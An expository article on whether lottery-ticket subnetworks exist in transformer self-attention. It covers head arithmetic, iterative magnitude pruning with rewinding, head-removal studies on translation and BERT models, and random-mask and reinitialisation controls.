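# The lottery ticket hypothesis in self-attention: can a few attention heads and connections do a transformer's work?

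## Attention heads, masks and the lottery ticket hypothesis

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large neural network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from the same starting weights, does as well as the whole network. Weights are the adjustable numbers a network uses to compute its output. They start at random values and change during training. The hypothesis is named after a lottery because a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that one of them has probably received good starting weights by chance.

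Frankle and Carbin worked with small networks that classify images. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, rely heavily on attention heads, units that move information from one word of a text to another. An experimenter can remove a transformer's individual weights, whole heads, or the connections along which heads pass information. If a small part of the network still works afterward, that may not mean the same thing in each case.

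### How one head works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer for machine translation, using vectors of 512 numbers. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value for that token. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values are what it copies from them.

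Take one token as the reader. The head scores every token in view by the dot product of the reader's query with that token's key, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query. (Without the division, long queries give large scores, and training slows because the next step becomes almost flat.) The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive shares that add up to 1. The head averages the values in those shares, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the reader's vector. With $X$ as the table of token vectors, one row per token, the whole computation is

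$$\text{head}(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)XW_V\,W_O .$$

As a toy example, suppose the text is "Ann hurt herself", with made-up vectors (1, 0) for "Ann", (0, 1) for "hurt" and (1, 1) for "herself". Suppose also that queries, keys and values are single numbers, so that $\sqrt{d_k}=1$ and each matrix is a pair of numbers: $W_Q=(1,1)$, $W_K=(1,-1)$, $W_V=(3,1)$, $W_O=(0,1)$.

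The query of "herself" is 1 + 1 = 2. The keys of the three tokens are 1, −1 and 0, so the scores are 2, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 0.135 and 1, which total 8.524. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117, so "herself" attends mostly to "Ann". The values are 3, 1 and 4, and their average weighted by these shares is 3.09. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives (0, 3.09), and adding this to the vector for "herself" changes it from (1, 1) to (1, 4.09).

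### A layer is a sum, and a head is two products

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each attention layer, each 64 numbers wide, joined their results end to end and multiplied the lot by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut that matrix into one block per head and pointed out that the arithmetic is the same as letting each head multiply by its own block and adding up the answers. A layer's output is therefore the sum of its heads' outputs, and a mask over heads, a list of zeros and ones $m_i$, has a very simple form:

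$$\text{layer}(X)=\sum_{i} m_i\,\text{head}_i(X).$$

Setting one $m_i$ to zero deletes one term and leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged, but it can affect later layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, and every later layer reads from that total. Removing a term in layer 2 can change which positions the heads in layer 5 attend to, so deleting a head may do much more or less damage than its own term would suggest.

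In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also appear only as a product, as do $W_V$ and $W_O$. The query-key product determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output product determines what information it copies from them and how it represents that information in its output. In the toy head, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ doubles every query and halves every key, so all the scores stay the same.

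Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state the general result as a theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Suppose two attention layers compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer share a query-key product (almost any random choice of weights meets the last two conditions). Then the layers have the same number of heads, and they differ only in the order of the heads and in invertible mixing inside each head, which cancels in the query-key and value-output products. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which puts a rotation between query and key that depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Tran and colleagues show that, with this encoding, the only query-key mixing that leaves the function unchanged consists of rotations and rescalings within pairs of coordinates. The value-output side still allows any invertible mixing.

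This has two consequences for pruning. First, an attention layer with eight typical heads has no exact equivalent with seven, so if a model still works after losing a head, that is because of the data or the tolerance of the rest of the model, not because the layer was algebraically redundant. Second, the pattern of zeros inside a head depends partly on what the head computes and partly on which equivalent set of weights training happened to reach. For example, suppose a head is two numbers wide and its $W_Q$ is the identity matrix, which is half zeros. Rotating the queries and keys together by 45 degrees leaves every score the same, but all four entries of $W_Q$ are then about 0.71 in size and none is zero.

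### The hypothesis and the pruning loop

Frankle and Carbin's formal hypothesis compares two training runs. In the first, a network $f(x;\theta)$ starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and reaches its lowest held-out loss at iteration $j$, with test accuracy $a$. The second run trains $f(x;m\odot\theta_0)$, where the mask $m$ has one entry per weight and the masked weights stay fixed at zero. It reaches its lowest held-out loss at iteration $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask keeps only a small fraction of the weights and still gives $j'\le j$ and $a'\ge a$. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

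That is a claim about existence, and it comes with no recipe. Their way of looking for the mask, iterative magnitude pruning, is a loop:

1. Draw random starting weights, save a copy, and set every entry of the mask to one.
2. Train the masked network to the end.
3. Find the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically the bottom 20%, and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Put every other surviving weight back to its saved starting value.
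5. Return to step 2, and stop once the subnetwork no longer keeps up with the full network. The last mask that did is the ticket.

Sparsity, the share of weights removed, grows more slowly with each round of pruning. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives it as $1-(1-p)^i$ after $i$ rounds at pruning rate $p$. At 20% a round, three rounds remove about half the weights, ten remove 89%, and fifteen remove just over 96%.

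Step 4, the reset, was new. People had pruned trained networks for decades, often cutting more than 90% of the weights, but they kept the trained values of the remaining weights. Resetting those weights to their initial values tests whether the smaller network could have been trained from the start. Frankle and Carbin also found that resetting after every pruning round preserved accuracy at smaller network sizes than training straight through all the rounds and resetting once at the end. Pruning everything in a single round also produced winning tickets, but they were larger.

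Their first network was LeNet, a fully connected network of 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Pruning helped up to a point. With 21% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network, and with 13.5% left, its test accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher. It didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights were left. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pruning raised the accuracy of three small convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small filters across an image) by up to 3.5 percentage points. They stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights were left.

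Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. VGG-19, a convolutional network of 20 million weights, yielded none at its usual learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Raising the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, a practice known as warmup, produced winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights remaining. For ResNet-18, a residual network, Frankle and Carbin found no settings that produced a winning ticket at the original learning rate.

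### Why larger networks needed rewinding

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this problem with a method called rewinding. They trained the full network for a small number of steps $k$ and saved the weights. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to these saved values instead of their random initial values. The rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

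Their explanation for why it works involves the random order in which networks see their training examples, which causes two copies with identical starting weights to end up with different final weights. Frankle and colleagues trained such pairs and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. They counted a network as stable if the error never rose by more than 2 percentage points along that line. LeNet was stable from the start of training, but for the larger networks, the error halfway between two trained copies rose to the level of guessing.

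Pruned subnetworks followed the same pattern, and the heavily pruned ones reached full accuracy only when they were stable. That meant rewinding ResNet-20 to step 500 (less than 1% of the way through training), VGG-16 to step 1,000 (1.6%), and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, to about epoch 5 (5.5%). Stability and full accuracy appeared at about the same point in training across several networks and a wide range of sparsities, but this doesn't show that instability causes the failure. The pattern does help explain why some groups found tickets and others, using bigger networks, found none.

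Frankle and colleagues also changed the vocabulary. They call any subnetwork that trains to full accuracy "matching" and keep "winning ticket" for one that does so from the original initialization, not from step 500. The change matters a good deal for transformers because most experiments on language models start from weights pre-trained on a huge body of text. Those weights are a legitimate starting point, and researchers conventionally speak of winning tickets there too. But a ticket in such a model can't be evidence about lucky random initial weights, because its starting weights have already been trained extensively.

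The loop is slow because every round is a full training run, and faster methods now compete with it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that a ResNet-20 with 99.3% of its weights removed reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a 7.9-minute search, compared with 68.3% after 95.2 minutes for pruning with rewinding. Its method clearly beats rewinding only at extreme sparsities. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) prunes gradually within a single training run and reports better accuracy than the loop. Such methods may replace iterative magnitude pruning for anyone who just wants a small network. Iterative magnitude pruning is useful here for measurement, because it holds the starting weights fixed while the mask changes.

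### What a mask can remove

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides pruning into unstructured methods, which zero out individual weights, and structured methods, which remove whole units. In attention, the unit is usually a head. A mask can also remove the connection from one token to another inside a head, which is neither a weight nor a unit. Vaswani and colleagues used such a mask to keep their model from using words it had yet to produce. They set the scores for those connections to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero.

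The table shows how differently these behave in the toy head. It gives the share of attention that "herself" gives to each of the three tokens, and the amount the head then writes into the vector for "herself".

| Removed | Share on "Ann" | Share on "hurt" | Share on "herself" | Amount written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 3.09 |
| One weight (the −1 in $W_K$) | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 3.34 |
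| The connection from "Ann" | 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 3.64 |
| The whole head | – | – | – | 0 |

Of the three deletions, only removing the whole head simply subtracts its output. When the connection from "Ann" is deleted, the softmax redistributes its 0.867 share to the other two tokens, because the shares must add up to 1, and in this case the head's output is larger than before. Deleting one key weight keeps every connection but spreads attention more evenly among them.

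Heads are also connected to each other. Because all layers read from and write to the same running total, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the output matrix of an early head by an input matrix of a later one. They treated the product as a virtual weight, which measures how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. Masking such a connection removes only what the later head receives from the earlier one, and both heads keep running.

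Sparsity figures for different kinds of mask are not comparable. In the original transformer, each head has four matrices of 512 by 64 numbers, or about 131,000 weights, so eight heads have just over a million. The feed-forward network that follows attention in each encoder layer has about twice that. Deleting 75% of the encoder's heads therefore removes roughly a quarter of its layers' weights. The number of possible masks differs even more. The encoder has 48 heads across six layers, so a head mask involves 48 yes-or-no choices, while a mask over the weights of the small LeNet network involves 266,000.

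### Three tests that are easy to confuse

One way to test whether the parts kept by a mask are enough is to apply the mask to the trained network and measure performance without retraining. We call this the removal test. If the network passes, it can do without the deleted parts without any further training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the remaining parts may have adapted to working with the deleted ones and might have performed well if they had been trained without them from the start.

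Frankle and Carbin's retraining test resets the parts of a network that survive pruning to their starting or early values, trains them alone, and compares the result with the full network trained in the same way. The test shows what the smaller network can learn from that start, but gives only indirect evidence of how the trained full network works.

A pruned network can work well even if its sparse structure trains poorly from scratch, and the reverse can also happen. Frankle and Carbin's project began with pruned networks that worked well after training, but whose sparse structure reached lower accuracy when others trained it from scratch. The opposite case appears in Frankle and colleagues' results for VGG-16, where a random selection of little more than a sixth of the weights could still train to full accuracy. Nobody would expect a trained VGG-16 to keep working after a random deletion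 of the other five sixths.

In the remaining test, the experimenter applies a mask to a network's random starting weights and measures its accuracy without training them. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* with masks produced by magnitude pruning. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance, but with the mask it got nearly 40%. When they kept only weights that had ended up large and had not changed sign during training, and replaced each starting value with a constant of the same sign, accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Later searches did much better. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts one that found, in a large random network, a "strong lottery ticket" that performed as well as a smaller trained network on ImageNet.

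Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training, so a masked network's performance doesn't show that the ability was already in the random weights. The bit count supports their description, since a mask over 266,000 weights can hold up to 266,000 bits of information about the task, all of it supplied by a search that used the training data. If a network still performs well with only a handful of its 48 heads, very little of that performance can have come from the mask, which holds at most 48 bits.

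### What the two controls rule out

A subnetwork that passes the retraining test should be compared with two controls. The random-mask control trains a subnetwork with the same number of parts, chosen at random, to test whether any subnetwork of that size would have passed. The reinitialisation control keeps the original mask but uses new random starting weights, to test whether the surviving structure matters and the original weights don't.

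Frankle and colleagues ran both on the same networks, with survivors reset to step 0. Figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Network (share of weights kept) | Full network | Pruned, original start | Random mask | Same mask, new random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (3.5%) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| VGG-16 with warmup (1.5%) | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| VGG-16, standard training (1.5%) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |

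With warmup, the pruned VGG-16 beats both controls by at least 2.5 points, so its mask and starting weights together provide a benefit that neither size nor structure explains. Under standard training, fresh random weights do as well as the original starting weights, but the mask still appears to be about 1.5 points better than a random one.

The random-mask control also shows at which sparsities a success is uninformative. With random masks, ResNet-20 matched the full network's accuracy as long as more than 80% of its weights remained, whereas VGG-16 did so down to 16.8%. Removing 80% of the weights with no loss is therefore a real finding about ResNet-20, where pruning with rewinding achieved it and random masks did not, but not about VGG-16, where random masks also achieved it. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when pre-trained language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement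 learning, a random subset of the parameters reliably suffices if it is dense enough, so there is no privileged subnetwork to find.

The way the random mask is drawn also matters. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) examines the finding that masks from several methods that prune before training do as well, and sometimes better, when their entries are shuffled at random within each layer. Such methods have therefore found only how many weights each layer should keep. The choice of individual weights matters more in masks from magnitude pruning after training. In the fully connected network examined in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), shuffling hurt these masks at much lower sparsities than it hurt masks chosen before training. A fair random mask for heads should therefore keep the same number of heads in each layer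 as the mask under test. Otherwise, the tested mask might do better only because it keeps more heads in, say, the middle layers.

Reinitialisation is the harder of the two controls to interpret. Frankle and Carbin found that LeNet tickets with new random weights began to lose accuracy when 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for tickets with their original starting weights. They took this as evidence that the particular starting values matter. Zhou and colleagues then showed that most of the detail in those values is unnecessary. Tickets did about as well with new random values, or with a single constant per layer, as long as each weight kept its original sign.

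In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason for the failure. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so unit 17 in one training run may do the job of unit 203 in another, and a mask made for the first run then removes the wrong connections in the second. The researchers trained two full networks, paired units whose activity correlated, and reordered the mask to match. On VGG-11, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the new weights trained better with the reordered mask than with the original, and on ResNet-20 the gap widened as sparsity rose. However, neither the reordered mask nor the original ticket did well from a completely untrained start, and both needed rewinding. A failed reinitialisation control can therefore mean that the mask has good structure but is not aligned with the new network's units.

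In attention, that repair should be easy for masks over whole heads and hard for masks over single weights. Whole heads, like hidden units, can swap places without changing what the layer computes, so it is enough to match each head to its counterpart. Single weights inside a head have no such counterparts, because the invertible mixing that Tran and colleagues describe can spread one weight's role over many. In a pre-trained model, the control with new random weights also discards everything the model learned from its text, so a poor score mostly measures how much pre-training helped.

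## Removing heads from trained translation and BERT models

Two studies from May 2019 tested how many of its attention heads a trained transformer needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads without retraining the model. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) kept training the model while they shut heads off. Both found that a trained model could do without many of its heads, but how many depended heavily on whether the remaining heads could adapt.

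### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues worked with two models. The first translates English into French. Its encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation one token at a time, using three kinds of attention. Encoder self-attention reads from one source word to another, decoder self-attention reads back over the translation so far, and encoder-decoder attention reads from the translation to the source. Each kind has six layers of 16 heads, for 288 heads in total. The second is BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

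"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" masked each attention head individually, leaving the others in place, and measured performance. The full translation model scored 36.05 BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of how closely a translation matches reference translations. Only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads changed that score by a statistically significant amount when masked, and masking four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Masking most of BERT's heads also made little difference.

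The researchers repeated the test on text from a different source (for the translation model, Reddit comments instead of news). The heads' effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, so they weren't just noise.

Next they cut a single layer down to its best head and left the other layers whole. In BERT, this caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for any layer. In the translation model, the loss was small for most layers, but it was 13.56 BLEU for the last encoder-decoder layer. These figures somewhat understate the damage, because the researchers chose the best head on the same sentences they used for scoring. When they chose it on one test set and scored it on another, the loss for that layer grew to 18.89 BLEU, and the cut made the translation model significantly worse for half of its layers.

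### The importance score

Removing heads from all layers at once requires an order of removal, because nobody can try every subset of 288 heads. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$ and $m_h$ is the head's mask entry, which is 1 while the head is present. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. A head therefore scores high if its output is large in a direction that affects the loss. Without the absolute value, examples where the head helps would cancel examples where it hurts.

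Michel (2020), in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, explains the score as a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when the head is removed. It extends the slope of the loss at $m_h=1$ in a straight line to $m_h=0$. This is faster than measuring each removal directly, because one forward and one backward pass per example gives the scores of all heads, while direct measurement takes a separate pass for each head.

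When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable damage. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Removing heads in order of the damage each had done when removed alone gave worse results than using the gradient score, even though the gradient score only estimates that damage.

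The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the heads in either encoder or decoder self-attention, but its translation quality collapsed when it lost more than 60% of its encoder-decoder heads. This is not surprising, since the decoder gets information about the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention.

### Dispensable alone, needed together

A model can do without almost any one head but not without half of them. To see why, suppose a model has to choose between two words. Three heads each add 2 to the right word's score, and the wrong word has a fixed score of 3. A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right word's probability.

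| Heads left | Score of right word | Answer | Loss | Importance score of each head left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | right | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4 | right | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2 | wrong | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0 | wrong | 3.05 | – |

Testing heads one at a time makes all three look dispensable, because the answer stays right when any one is removed, but removing any two makes it wrong. Importance scores computed only once, on the full model, have a similar problem. They predict that each removal will add 0.09 to the loss, or 0.28 for all three, but removing all three actually adds 3.00. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps, because removing a head raises the scores of those that remain.

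Real models show the same effect to varying degrees. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests this in models that take both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer on some examples, and in 85.5% of those examples, no single head's removal was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing heads one at a time may therefore give nearly the right result for some models but a badly misleading one for others.

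This is why Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, object to ranking heads in isolation. They group heads with similar attention patterns and keep one from each group, though they still choose it using a gradient score like the 2019 one. Heads also overlap in function with other parts of the model. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that BERT relies more on its heads when fewer of its feed-forward layers remain, an interaction that neither 2019 study tested.

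### Heads with recognisable roles

Voita and colleagues wanted to know what the important heads do. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each with the original transformer's 48 encoder heads, and ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the model's top-scoring output word. A few heads in each layer dominated the ranking, and many of these had one of three roles:

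- **Positional heads** give their strongest attention to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this is the word just before or just after.
- **Syntactic heads** pick out a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common distance. On film subtitles, the best head for getting from an object to its verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the rule. For adjectives, which usually stand next to their noun, the best head barely beat the rule.
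- **A rare-word head** in the first layer points to the least frequent word in the sentence. On subtitles it did so in 66% of the sentences whose rarest word was outside the 500 most common.

That left the heads with no obvious role. They might be redundant, or they might do something useful that is hard to describe.

### Gates that learn to close

To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and added a penalty for every gate that wasn't zero. The number of non-zero entries in a list is its L0 norm. Gradient descent can't minimise it directly, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no slope to follow. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution between 0 and 1 that has some probability of landing exactly on 0 or exactly on 1. Training adjusts the shape of each distribution, and the penalty uses the probability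 that each gate is open:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr).$$

They started from a fully trained model and continued training it with this loss. A larger $\lambda$ generally closes more gates. By the end, almost every gate was clearly open or closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

In the first experiments, only the encoder heads had gates, and the decoder's weights were frozen so that the decoder couldn't take over the work of closed heads. On English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by just 0.15. On subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered it by 0.25, so at least two of the six encoder layers had no attention at all. Subtitles are shorter and probably simpler, which may be why fewer heads were enough. A theoretical result also links the number of heads needed to the complexity of the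 data. In the simplified attention model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a network with $H$ heads and data with $F$ hidden features can lose about $H-F$ heads, leaving roughly one per feature.

When 17 encoder heads were left, every role was still present among them, which Voita and colleagues took as confirmation that the heads with roles are the important ones. But the encoder kept training during pruning, and some roles moved to other heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntax as other heads were pruned. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that if the surviving heads change too much, they no longer correspond clearly to the original ones, so we may not learn much about the original model from their importance after pruning.

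### How much does adaptation help?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared both 2019 methods on the same models. They also tested their own method, which learns which heads to keep while the model's weights stay frozen. The BERT figures are accuracy on MultiNLI, where guessing gets about 33%. The translation figures are BLEU scores for German to English.

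| Model and heads left | Gradient score, weights frozen | Learned choice, weights frozen | L0 gates, weights training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 48 of 144 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.24 |
| BERT, 24 of 144 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 |
| BERT, 12 of 144 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 |
| Translation, 48 of 72 | 2.64 | 31.58 | 34.20 |
| Translation, 24 of 72 | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.44 |

The models in the first two columns have the same trained weights and differ only in which heads they keep. With 24 BERT heads left, choosing better heads raises the score by 23 points, so the sharp drop that Michel and colleagues saw is partly due to not finding the right heads. Training the weights as well adds another 10 points, although some of that gain may come from the gates selecting better heads.

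The translation figures for the gradient score call for some caution. Michel and colleagues had reported that a similar German-to-English model kept 85–90% of its BLEU after losing up to 40% of its heads, but in Li and colleagues' version BLEU fell to 11.18 after the model lost only 12 of its 72 heads.

### A failed reuse on English to German

A year after Voita and colleagues' study, Behnke and Heafield tried the same method on English-to-German translation in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*. They used the original code and training scripts, put gates on all the attention heads, and averaged BLEU over three test sets. The unpruned model scored 30.3.

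| $\lambda$ | Heads removed | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | −0.3 |
| 0.10 | 53% | −2.0 |
| 0.15 | 67% | −4.3 |

Voita and colleagues removed 60% of all heads from an English-to-Russian model with a loss of about 0.24 BLEU. Behnke and Heafield continued training the pruned models for as long as they had trained the original, and tried other learning rates and schedules, but the pruned models didn't recover. Their own method, which removes heads early in training, did much better on other models.

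Translation into German probably doesn't just need more heads. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed a random 60% of the heads from an English-to-German model, fine-tuned what was left, and lost only 0.07 BLEU. The gates are a more likely cause. Li and colleagues found $\lambda$ hard to tune. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of surviving heads from 30 to 11, and in places a higher $\lambda$ left more heads. These results don't identify the cause in Behnke and Heafield's case, but they do mean that a bad score after pruning can come from the pruning procedure rather than a lack of heads.

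### What removal can show about tickets

Neither 2019 study ran the retraining test on the surviving heads. Voita and colleagues came closest by training models from scratch, with new random weights and the same number of heads in each layer as had survived. This is the reinitialisation control that is supposed to accompany the retraining test.

Budhraja and colleagues ran the random-mask control, also on English-to-Russian translation. The table combines the two studies and shows each change in BLEU relative to that study's own full model.

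| Heads removed (approx.) | L0 gates | Same shape, trained from scratch | Random heads, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| 82% | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.12 |

Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. The gap between the first two columns fits that idea, but it would also appear if the original starting weights were especially good, or if the pruned models benefited from more training. Extra training seems to matter, since the randomly pruned models at 50% scored higher than the full model they came from.

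With up to about 60% of heads removed, models that kept random heads did as well as those that kept the heads chosen by the gates, so success at that level is no evidence of a special subnetwork. With 75% or more removed, the models pruned using gates scored 0.3 to 0.4 BLEU higher. This might be a real advantage, but the difference is small, and the two research groups trained and tested their models separately. Budhraja and colleagues also found no consistent benefit in sparing the layers that Voita and colleagues had identified as important. However, they picked heads at random within those layers, so they didn't test whether the heads with recognisable roles are special.

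Removing a random half of the heads from fine-tuned BERT also reduced accuracy only slightly, by less than 1 percentage point on average over four tasks. With 90% of its heads removed, BERT still got 75.1% on MultiNLI, close to what the L0 gates achieved with slightly fewer heads in Li and colleagues' comparison.

If a trained model still works well after some heads are removed, the remaining heads are at best candidates for a ticket, because their weights were trained alongside the removed heads. A model that gets worse may still contain a ticket. Michel and colleagues' translation model deteriorated sharply when more than 20% of its heads were removed without retraining, but Voita and colleagues trained a model with 60% fewer heads from new random weights that came within 0.65 BLEU of the full model.

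## Lottery tickets in translation transformers

Other groups working on machine translation ran the retraining test that both 2019 head studies left out, first masking individual weights and then whole heads.

### Single weights

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) looked for winning tickets in a transformer and found none. They trained Transformer Base, the smaller of the two standard sizes, to translate English into German, and it averaged 27.29 BLEU over five runs. They then repeated the training while gradually removing between 50% and 98% of the weights. At each sparsity they saved five masks, reset the surviving weights to their random starting values, and trained five copies from each mask. The copies never matched the pruned model their mask came from. Copies with new random weights also fell short, even with twice as many training steps,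 and the gap grew with sparsity.

Gale and colleagues saw the same failure in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so it wasn't specific to attention. Frankle and colleagues later found matching subnetworks in ResNet-50 by rewinding. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) tried rewinding on transformers in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*. They pruned 20% of the remaining weights per round and reset the rest to the values they had after 1,000 of 50,000 training updates. Transformer Big, the larger standard size, scored 28.9 BLEU with 67% of its weights removed, compared with 29.2 for the full model. In Transformer Base, pruning in rounds mattered more than rewinding.

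Yu and colleagues used a looser definition of a winning ticket than Frankle and Carbin. A subnetwork qualified if it beat a randomly initialised one of the same size, even if it didn't match the full model. Random subnetworks were harder to beat when the mask covered the embeddings (the table that gives each token its first vector), because they held up fairly well. When only the attention and feed-forward layers were pruned, random subnetworks got worse much faster. Many of the weights that a transformer can lose at random are therefore in its embeddings, so a sparsity figure that includes them is little evidence of how much of the attention layers can be pruned.

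Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, directly compared different starting points, again with Transformer Base on English to German. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over two runs. For the last column, they kept only the sign of each weight from the early checkpoint and gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude.

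| Weights removed | Reset to random start | Reset to early checkpoint | Signs from early checkpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 25.4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| 60% | 24.9 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| 80% | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| 90% | 20.9 | 21.7 | 21.6 |

At 50% sparsity, resetting the remaining weights to their random initial values lowers the score by 1.4 BLEU, while resetting them to an early checkpoint lowers it by only 0.2. Even with the checkpoint, the model loses 2 BLEU when 80% of its weights are pruned. Frankle and colleagues' heavily pruned convolutional networks kept their accuracy with far fewer weights, but they had the easier task of sorting small images into ten classes.

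The last column extends Zhou and colleagues' finding about signs to a much larger model. When Brix and colleagues assigned the signs at random at 50% sparsity, the score fell to 24.6. However, the signs they kept came from a checkpoint taken after 25,000 training steps, not from the random starting weights. They also took a new checkpoint from each pruned run instead of returning to the first one. This adds 25,000 steps per round, or 200,000 by the time the mask reaches 80% sparsity, compared with 500,000 for a full training run, so the weights had learned a good deal before the final run began.

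*Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers* (Movva and Zhao, 2020) examines how pruning individual weights affects attention heads, comparing the attention patterns of a full Transformer Big with those of pruned versions on 3,000 sentences. After seven rounds of pruning, the model had lost 79% of its weights outside the embeddings, or 66% of all its weights, but its BLEU score had fallen only from 27.77 to 27.61. After an eighth round, Movva and Zhao scored how similar each layer's attention was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Decoder self-attention scored 0.99, and encoder layers 2 to 6 were very close to 1. Encoder-decoder attention changed slightly more, and the first encoder layer changed much more, scoring 0.62.

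Movva and Zhao never reset the weights, which helps explain that consistency. After each round of pruning, they rewound only the learning rate and continued from the trained values, so the pruned model kept the attention patterns it had already learned. The comparison also covers a layer's 16 heads together, so its score can stay high even if the heads exchange parts of their roles. Once sparsity passed about 56%, however, small classifiers trained on the encoder's vectors became worse at telling which words refer to the same thing and at identifying a preposition's role. BLEU hardly changed at that point, so a subnetwork can match the full model's BLEU score even when its vectors encode less of this information.

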